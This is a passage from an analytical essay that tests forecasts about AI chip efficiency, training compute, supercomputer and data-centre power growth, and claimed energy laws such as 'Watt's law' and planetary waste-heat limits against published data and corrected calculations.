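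Meta chose a power limit of 960 watts per GPU and installed about 83,000 GPUs. Once the cluster was running, engineers measured some spare power and raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which made training 2 to 3 percent faster.

Meta's result supports Veedrac's view of how chips behave. At 1,200 watts per GPU, adding more GPUs and running them at lower power was a better use of the next megawatt than giving each GPU more power. The result also supports Cannell's view of what is scarce, since Ardestani and colleagues write that power supply has overtaken accelerator supply as the main bottleneck. The gain was modest, with 12,000 more GPUs in the plan raising throughput by roughly a tenth. That figure comes from a simulator, though the simulator's estimates fit the measured H100 curves reasonably well.

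Moore's law affects how much it costs to save energy by spreading work over more silicon. Cannell estimated in the original exchange that electricity and cooling made up about a quarter of the cost of running a recent consumer GPU. Veedrac thought that power mattered but cost less than the hardware, and Ardestani and colleagues confirm this for Meta, where the buildings and accelerators cost far more than the electricity. Saving energy this way is therefore expensive, and it gets cheaper only if transistors do. If transistors on the newest nodes now cost more each, the end of cheap scaling takes away one way to save energy, but it doesn't by itself set a limit on energy use.

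### Transistors per area and operations per dollar

Cannell's position also depends on distinguishing several measures. Early in the exchange he said that operations per dollar would mostly follow operations per joule. Under his later post on the end of Moore's law, another commenter offered him a $1,000 bet, at even odds, that computing per dollar would keep doubling at least every three years for six years. Cannell said he might accept if they could agree on definitions, but objected that his post was about Moore's law, which concerns how many transistors factories can put in a given area in large production runs. He described this as a major input to FLOP per dollar but a separate quantity. He expected FLOP per dollar to keep improving for a while after Moore's law ended, because designers could still get more out of each circuit.

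They never made the bet. Cannell later said he might have won a narrow version of it, because the H100's price had risen about as much as its speed. His distinction is right, and it weakens the claim that an end to Moore's law implies an energy limit. If operations per dollar can improve after density stops rising, operations per joule can too.

He did think that the two would become problems together. He put the density of the H100's process at about 10 billion transistors per square centimetre and the practical limit at about 500 billion. He estimated that the energy per switch could fall only from 5 × 10^-18 joules to about 2 × 10^-18. Fifty times the transistors, each using two-fifths of the energy per switch, would give off 20 times the heat at the same clock speed. For a chip like the H100, that is about 17 watts per square millimetre, well above the several watts per square millimetre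 that Zhirnov and colleagues considered a practical limit for cooling.

The starting figure is probably too low, so it understates the possible savings. It matches the H100's average energy per transistor per clock cycle, which is well below the energy a transistor uses when it switches. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, is much more optimistic. Even so, it is plausible that heat would limit transistor density before physical space does, as Cannell described.

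### Cannell's forecast for 2028

In late 2021, Cannell gave a 65 percent chance that ordinary GPUs and similar chips would do about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance that they would do about 100 times as many. He soon called this a "zero-effort guess" and attributed a factor of about 2 in the tenfold gain to better manufacturing and a factor of about 5 to better matrix units for low-precision numbers.

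Veedrac was more pessimistic about manufacturing, pointing out that even transistor density would not grow tenfold in the remaining six years, and that energy per switch improves more slowly than density. If density doubled every 2.5 years, it would have grown 5.6-fold.

Veedrac's retrospective, published about four years after the 2021 post, revisited the forecast and put the gain so far at about 2.9 times in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate came from the AI model Claude, and Veedrac presented it with some irony, but Nvidia's ratings support it. The A100 was the leading chip when Cannell made the forecast.

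| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule | Relative to the A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The retrospective also extrapolated to a gain of roughly 8 times by 2028. That figure follows if the 2.9-fold gain took the four years between the A100's release and the B200's. The same pace counted from the date of the forecast gives about 6 times by the end of 2028.

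Evidence from 2026 changes this assessment only slightly. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that a fixed amount of power yields 1.9 times as much training throughput with GB200s as with H100s. Multiplying this by the H100's rated gain of 1.8 over the A100 gives about 3.4 times the A100's performance per watt, although this combines a rating with a projection for a whole cluster. To reach 10 times the A100's performance per watt at its rated power of 1,800 to 2,300 watts, Rubin would have to do 14 to 18 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. That is six to eight times the B200's speed, while the B200 was only 2.2 times as fast as the H100.

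In a fixed number format, Cannell's 65 percent now looks too high, and his 10 percent for a hundredfold gain looks far too high. But if lower-precision formats count, the tenfold gain arrived in 2024. The B200 does about 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts, 13 times as many per joule as the A100 does at 16 bits. Cannell's forecast gives some support for counting them, because he said that most of the gain would come from low-precision matrix units. However, he never specified a format, and a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one.

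Cannell's estimate for manufacturing, a factor of about 2, has held up best. TSMC's figures imply that the same circuit at the same speed uses about 2.2 times less power on N3E than on N7, the process generation used for the A100.

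## Why AI computing and its electricity use outgrow transistor counts

The tenfold gain in operations per joule that Cannell forecast would lower AI's electricity use only if the number of operations grew less than tenfold over the same years. It has grown much faster. People who argue that AI's power use must rise usually compare this growth with Moore's law, a comparison that dates from a 2018 analysis.

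### Training compute from 1959 to 2026

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, for well-known AI systems. In the largest training runs, it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that until about 2012, training compute had doubled roughly every two years, about the pace of Moore's law. OpenAI attributed the slower growth before 2012 to limits on how much computing a training run could use and to researchers' unwillingness to spend more on one experiment. The older data have errors of up to a factor of ten.

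The 3.4-month doubling could not have lasted long. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program at the top of OpenAI's chart, took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in 2017. If that pace had continued for nine more years, the largest runs would have reached about 5.5 × 10^32 operations. At the H100's rated 0.71 picojoules per operation, one such run would need about 3.9 × 10^20 joules, more than half of the world's annual energy use.

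Growth in training compute has slowed but is still much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The rate OpenAI reported was about 11.5-fold a year. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas doubling every two years would have given about sevenfold. The first half of the claim, that AI computing outgrows transistor counts, is therefore correct.

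### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the time they run. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the same analysis, includes sample calculations that let us separate these factors. AlexNet was an image-recognition network from 2012. Neural Architecture Search, a project from a few years later, trained 12,800 small networks to find a better design. OpenAI assumed that both ran at a third of their chips' rated speed.

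| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Growth | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 400 | 70% |
| Days | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1 | 19% |
| Speed of one chip (trillion operations per second) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 11% |
| Training compute | | | 5,400 | 100% |

Moore's law accounts for at most the last of the three factors. The two kinds of chip came out about three years apart, and a two-year doubling gives 2.8 over that time, close to the actual 2.7. The rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer. (When OpenAI counted the operations directly, it got a total about 30 percent lower for the second project. It aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.)

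Chip speed has contributed more since then. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, whose study of AI supercomputers is described below, found that the number of chips in the leading machines and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The three factors together give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the fivefold growth in training compute. The estimates come from different sets of machines and models, and developers have probably also given single runs a larger share of their chips.

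Higher transistor counts explain only part of the gain in chip speed. The next table compares Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, with xAI's Colossus, the leading one in March 2025.

| | Summit | Colossus | Growth | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2 | 49% |
| Transistors per chip (billion) | 21.1 | 80 | 3.8 | 33% |
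| 16-bit operations per second per transistor | 5,900 | 12,400 | 2.1 | 18% |
| Speed of the whole machine (operations per second) | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 57 | 100% |

(Pilz and colleagues print Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19, but 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips at 125 trillion operations per second make a tenth of that. The lower number also fits their statement that Colossus was over 50 times as fast.)

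Transistor counts account for about a third of the growth between these two machines. Transistors per chip rose 3.8-fold in six years, compared with the eightfold rise that doubling every two years would have produced.

Adding chips to a training run of fixed length raises both its power draw and its energy use, while lengthening the run raises only its energy use. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If developers want training compute to keep growing at the same rate after that, they will have to add chips faster, so the power draw of training runs will also rise faster.

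### Five years of AI supercomputers

The best data on power come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected public information, mostly from company announcements and supercomputer rankings, on about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted growth rates to the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

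| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit operations per second) | 2.5 | 98 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 4.3 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 | 25 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 10 |

Power is performance divided by performance per watt, so over five years it grows by a factor of 98 ÷ 4.3, or about 23. Pilz and colleagues also fitted power directly and summarised the result as a doubling every year, which would give 32-fold growth. The difference is mostly due to rounding, since a section heading in their paper gives the doubling time as 13 months, which implies about 25-fold growth in five years.

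Most of the 23-fold rise in power came from using more chips. Ten times as many chips would use ten times the power, and the remaining factor of about 2.2 comes from higher power per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by other equipment. Nvidia's rated power per chip rose by a similar factor, from 300 watts for the V100 to 700 watts for the H100.

These rates come from a sample that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They used the chips' advertised speeds and estimated the power of many machines. Errors in these figures still seem very unlikely to reverse the result, because the efficiency gain would have to be more than 20 times as large as estimated.

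The next table shows what would have happened to power over five years at other rates.

| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth in power over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.34 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 1.41 (doubling every two years) | 17 |
| 2.5 | None | 98 |
| 1.41 (doubling every two years) | 1.34 | 1.3 |

Neither the growth in computing nor the growth in efficiency follows from Moore's law. In the last row, computing grows exactly as fast as Moore's law, yet power still rises by 30 percent. Nvidia's 1,250-fold gain in operations per joule over 12 years is 1.8-fold a year, so a program that could use all the shorter numbers and skipped zeros could have increased its computing faster than Moore's law on a constant power supply. The claim gives the right answer for AI mainly because chip efficiency has happened to improve at close to the pace of Moore's law, while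 computing has grown much faster than both.

### Power and spending

Power has grown almost exactly as fast as spending on hardware. Colossus cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, or 43 watts for every thousand dollars. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if their trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, or 45 watts for every thousand dollars.

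The reason is arithmetic:

growth in power = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar ÷ growth in operations per joule

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and that operations per joule grow about 1.4-fold a year. Because these rates are close, power grows only about 6 percent a year faster than spending. If transistors at the newest nodes become more expensive and operations per dollar stall, each dollar will buy fewer chips and therefore fewer watts, which would slow the growth in electricity use unless companies spent more to make up for it.

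So far, AI companies have greatly increased their spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Electricity use grows with the number of chips this money buys. Moore's law affects it only through the price and efficiency of each chip.

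Spending cannot grow like this indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which are equivalent in computing power to about 20 million H100s. After that, further growth would require an economic transformation.

### The largest sites and the world total

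Single data centres have grown faster since the supercomputer study ended. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for power capacity at one site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Over nearly the same period, the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, growing 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the computing rate by the power rate shows that computing per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, which agrees with the trend for chips.

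Different AI data centers hold the records for power capacity and computing capacity. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest by power, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, has about 946 megawatts but the most computing capacity, equal to 1.5 million H100s. The power figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40 percent at peak. They are also capacities, so the sites may draw less.

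Building plans suggest that the record for power at a single site will soon grow more slowly. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times the present record after about a year and a half, whereas doubling every 10 months would give about 3.5 times. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so any larger one due by then would probably already be under construction and on Epoch AI's list. But the list may be incomplete, and about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

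The total for all AI computing depends on how many such sites companies build. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That growth should slow, because a stock cannot for long grow faster than the additions to it, and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly additions have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

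At the end of 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, capacity would reach about 550 gigawatts by the end of 2030, nearly three times Bain's forecast of 200. Morales (2026) reported a far lower forecast from the International Energy Agency in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The forecasts may start from different totals, but a spread this wide cannot come from disagreement about chip efficiency, which has improved at a fairly steady rate. They differ mostly in how much they expect companies to build.

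### Training runs smaller than outsiders thought

Much of the evidence on training compute comes from outside estimates, because companies rarely publish the numbers. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

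In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure in the statement includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its answers. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement's use of "most" allows for larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models.

If outsiders have overestimated other companies' runs as well, training compute has grown less than fivefold a year. This error affects the evidence on power less, because Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment.

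Kaplan's figure also implies that one training run needs only a small share of a large site's capacity. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s that reach a third of their rated speed would use about 130 million kilowatt-hours if each H100 accounts for 1,500 watts at the site, as at Colossus. Over 100 days, that averages about 53 megawatts, roughly a twentieth of the capacity of the New Carlisle site. Research experiments, other training runs and answering users' requests can take up the rest. A trend in the size of the largest training run is therefore a poor guide to a company's electricity use.

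Better algorithms reduce the energy needed to reach a given result. A separate study by OpenAI found that one translation model matched an older one with 61 times less training compute three years later, and that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less after one year. These gains are much larger than the gains from chips over the same periods. But companies have used them to train more capable models and serve more users rather than to cut their total computing, and their power use has risen throughout.

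### Lu's efficiency doublings

Several writers have proposed a law for AI's energy use to replace Moore's law. In *The Race to Efficiency*, Chien-Ping Lu (2025) started from the scaling laws of language models, which relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lu assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −κ, with κ = 0.048 (unrelated to Dennard's scaling factor κ). Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only about 3 percent.

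Lu then let computing efficiency double γ times a year while power stays constant. Compute accumulates faster each year, and after t years the loss, as a share of its starting value, is

R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) ÷ (γ × ln 2))^(−κ)

Lu's target is R = 0.68. With a starting loss of 1, a model that reaches this target gives the right next word, or part of a word, a probability of about 50 percent on average. Reaching it takes about 3,000 times the starting compute. The formula gives the following times for reaching the target, including two for rates that Lu did not consider.

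| Assumption | Doublings of computing rate per year | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| No efficiency gains, constant power | 0 | about 3,000 |
| Efficiency of AI supercomputers, constant power | 0.42 | 23 |
| Efficiency at the pace of Moore's law, constant power | 0.5 | 20 |
| Efficiency doubling every six months, constant power | 2 | 6 |
| Efficiency and power both growing as in AI supercomputers | 1.32 | 9 |

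Lu concluded that AI may need efficiency to double at least every six months to keep improving at its present pace. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on assuming constant power, which Lu described as giving an upper bound on performance. Power in the leading machines has doubled about every 13 months. The last row of the table includes that growth and reaches the target in about nine years without faster efficiency gains, though power would by then have risen more than 200-fold. Lu's rates for γ are also illustrative, and the 2025 paper does not derive them from energy measurements.

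A second paper supplies some data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, wrote the relation as

energy = logical compute ÷ efficiency

Logical compute is the number of operations a model would take if a computer ran them all at the same precision. Efficiency then includes everything that lets real hardware do the same work with less energy. Lu divided it into four factors, one each for the chip, the number format, the model's architecture and the whole system.

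To set a rate of improvement, Lu converted two published trends into doublings per year. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, so efficiency doubled 0.75 times a year. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the cost of answers as good as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold, so the number of answers per dollar doubled 4.1 times a year.

Neither trend measures the efficiency in Lu's formula. The networks that matched AlexNet used fewer operations, so the saving is a reduction in logical compute, the formula's numerator. The 280-fold fall is in cost, which also depends on competition between sellers and on smaller models that perform as well as GPT-3.5. Lu acknowledged that the two rates are not comparable and that AI has no single agreed pace.

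The supercomputer study measures a quantity closer to the one in the formula, and it gives 0.42 doublings a year at a fixed number format. Shorter formats and better architectures would raise that figure. The system factor has probably added little in training. An online comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists the share of peak chip speed that large training runs have reached, which varied less than twofold over six years.

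By definition, compute can grow only if energy use or efficiency grows. Lu's claim that efficiency doublings are "required" does not follow from this, because energy use can grow instead. Developers have relied on both, and Lu granted that larger power budgets can supply part of the growth.

### Watt's law

The "Watt's Law" that CSIS proposed has the same form. AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which the policy brief measures in tokens per joule. In units,

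tokens per second = joules per second × tokens per joule

This is also true by definition, but it concerns the amount of text a system produces. A model that writes twice as many tokens per second is not twice as capable, and Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress suggests that capability can rise greatly without more power.

In the brief, Maryam Khan Cope wrote that Watt's law is neither a law of physics nor a guaranteed schedule of doublings. The only rate in the brief is an older Epoch AI estimate that operations per second per dollar double about every 2.5 years, which measures cost rather than energy use. The other evidence is mostly examples. For instance, ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, told investors in 2024 that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability".

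Watt's law can't be used to forecast without a growth rate. The supercomputer data provide rates for its two terms, power and efficiency, if we count operations instead of tokens. Over five years power grew 23-fold and efficiency 4.3-fold, so power accounted for about two thirds of the doublings in performance. Cope's emphasis on power is right for that period. It is less clear whether power now limits growth more than chips or money do. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint by 2030, while a December 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think.

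### Planetary heat limits

Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the space company Blue Origin carried the extrapolation much further. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated when energy use would reach several physical limits if it kept growing at a constant rate r. The time is

t = k ÷ r

where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by today's energy use. One of their limits is waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet has to radiate it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit at the point where the surface reaches 100 °C, which by their formula takes about 14 million exajoules of extra heat a year. The world uses 633 exajoules a year, so k is the logarithm of about 22,000, or 10. With growth of 15 percent a year, the planet reaches the limit in 67 years.

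Nachtrieb and Smith's main error is to start from all energy use, including cars, heating and steelmaking. The 15 percent is the recent annual growth rate of data centres alone, which use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, or roughly 1.5 exajoules a year. Starting from 1.5 exajoules gives a much later date.

| What grows at 15% a year | Limit | k | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use | Surface at 100 °C | 10.0 | 67 |
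| Data centres only | Surface at 100 °C | 16.0 | 107 |
| All energy use | Surface 10 °C warmer than now | 6.8 | 45 |
| Data centres only | Surface 10 °C warmer than now | 12.8 | 86 |

The two lower limits respond to an objection in DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), which calls 67 years an upper bound because Earth would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled. The post is right about the temperature, but it treats the starting figure as the energy use of data centres alone. On that basis, even the 10-degree limit is 86 years away, which is longer than the supposed upper bound.

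The data are also a poor match for the claim about AI, because the chart behind the 15 percent shows the capacity of all data centres, most of which did non-AI work for most of the period. AI computing has grown much faster, from a smaller base.

The heat limit also depends on the source of electricity. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains that burning fuel and splitting atoms add heat to the planet because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar and wind power mostly redirect heat that the sun has already delivered, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026). Nachtrieb and Smith distinguish these two kinds of source in their text, but their formula counts all energy use as new heat.

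Even with these corrections, the calculation assumes that a growth rate from the past five years will hold for a century, during which data centres' energy use would grow about nine-million-fold. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling held for about five years, and growth slowed within a few years after that. Waste heat currently causes little warming. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) puts it at 0.012 °C, and a simple radiation formula gives the same figure for 633 exajoules a year. Data centres account for about 0.00003 °C of this.
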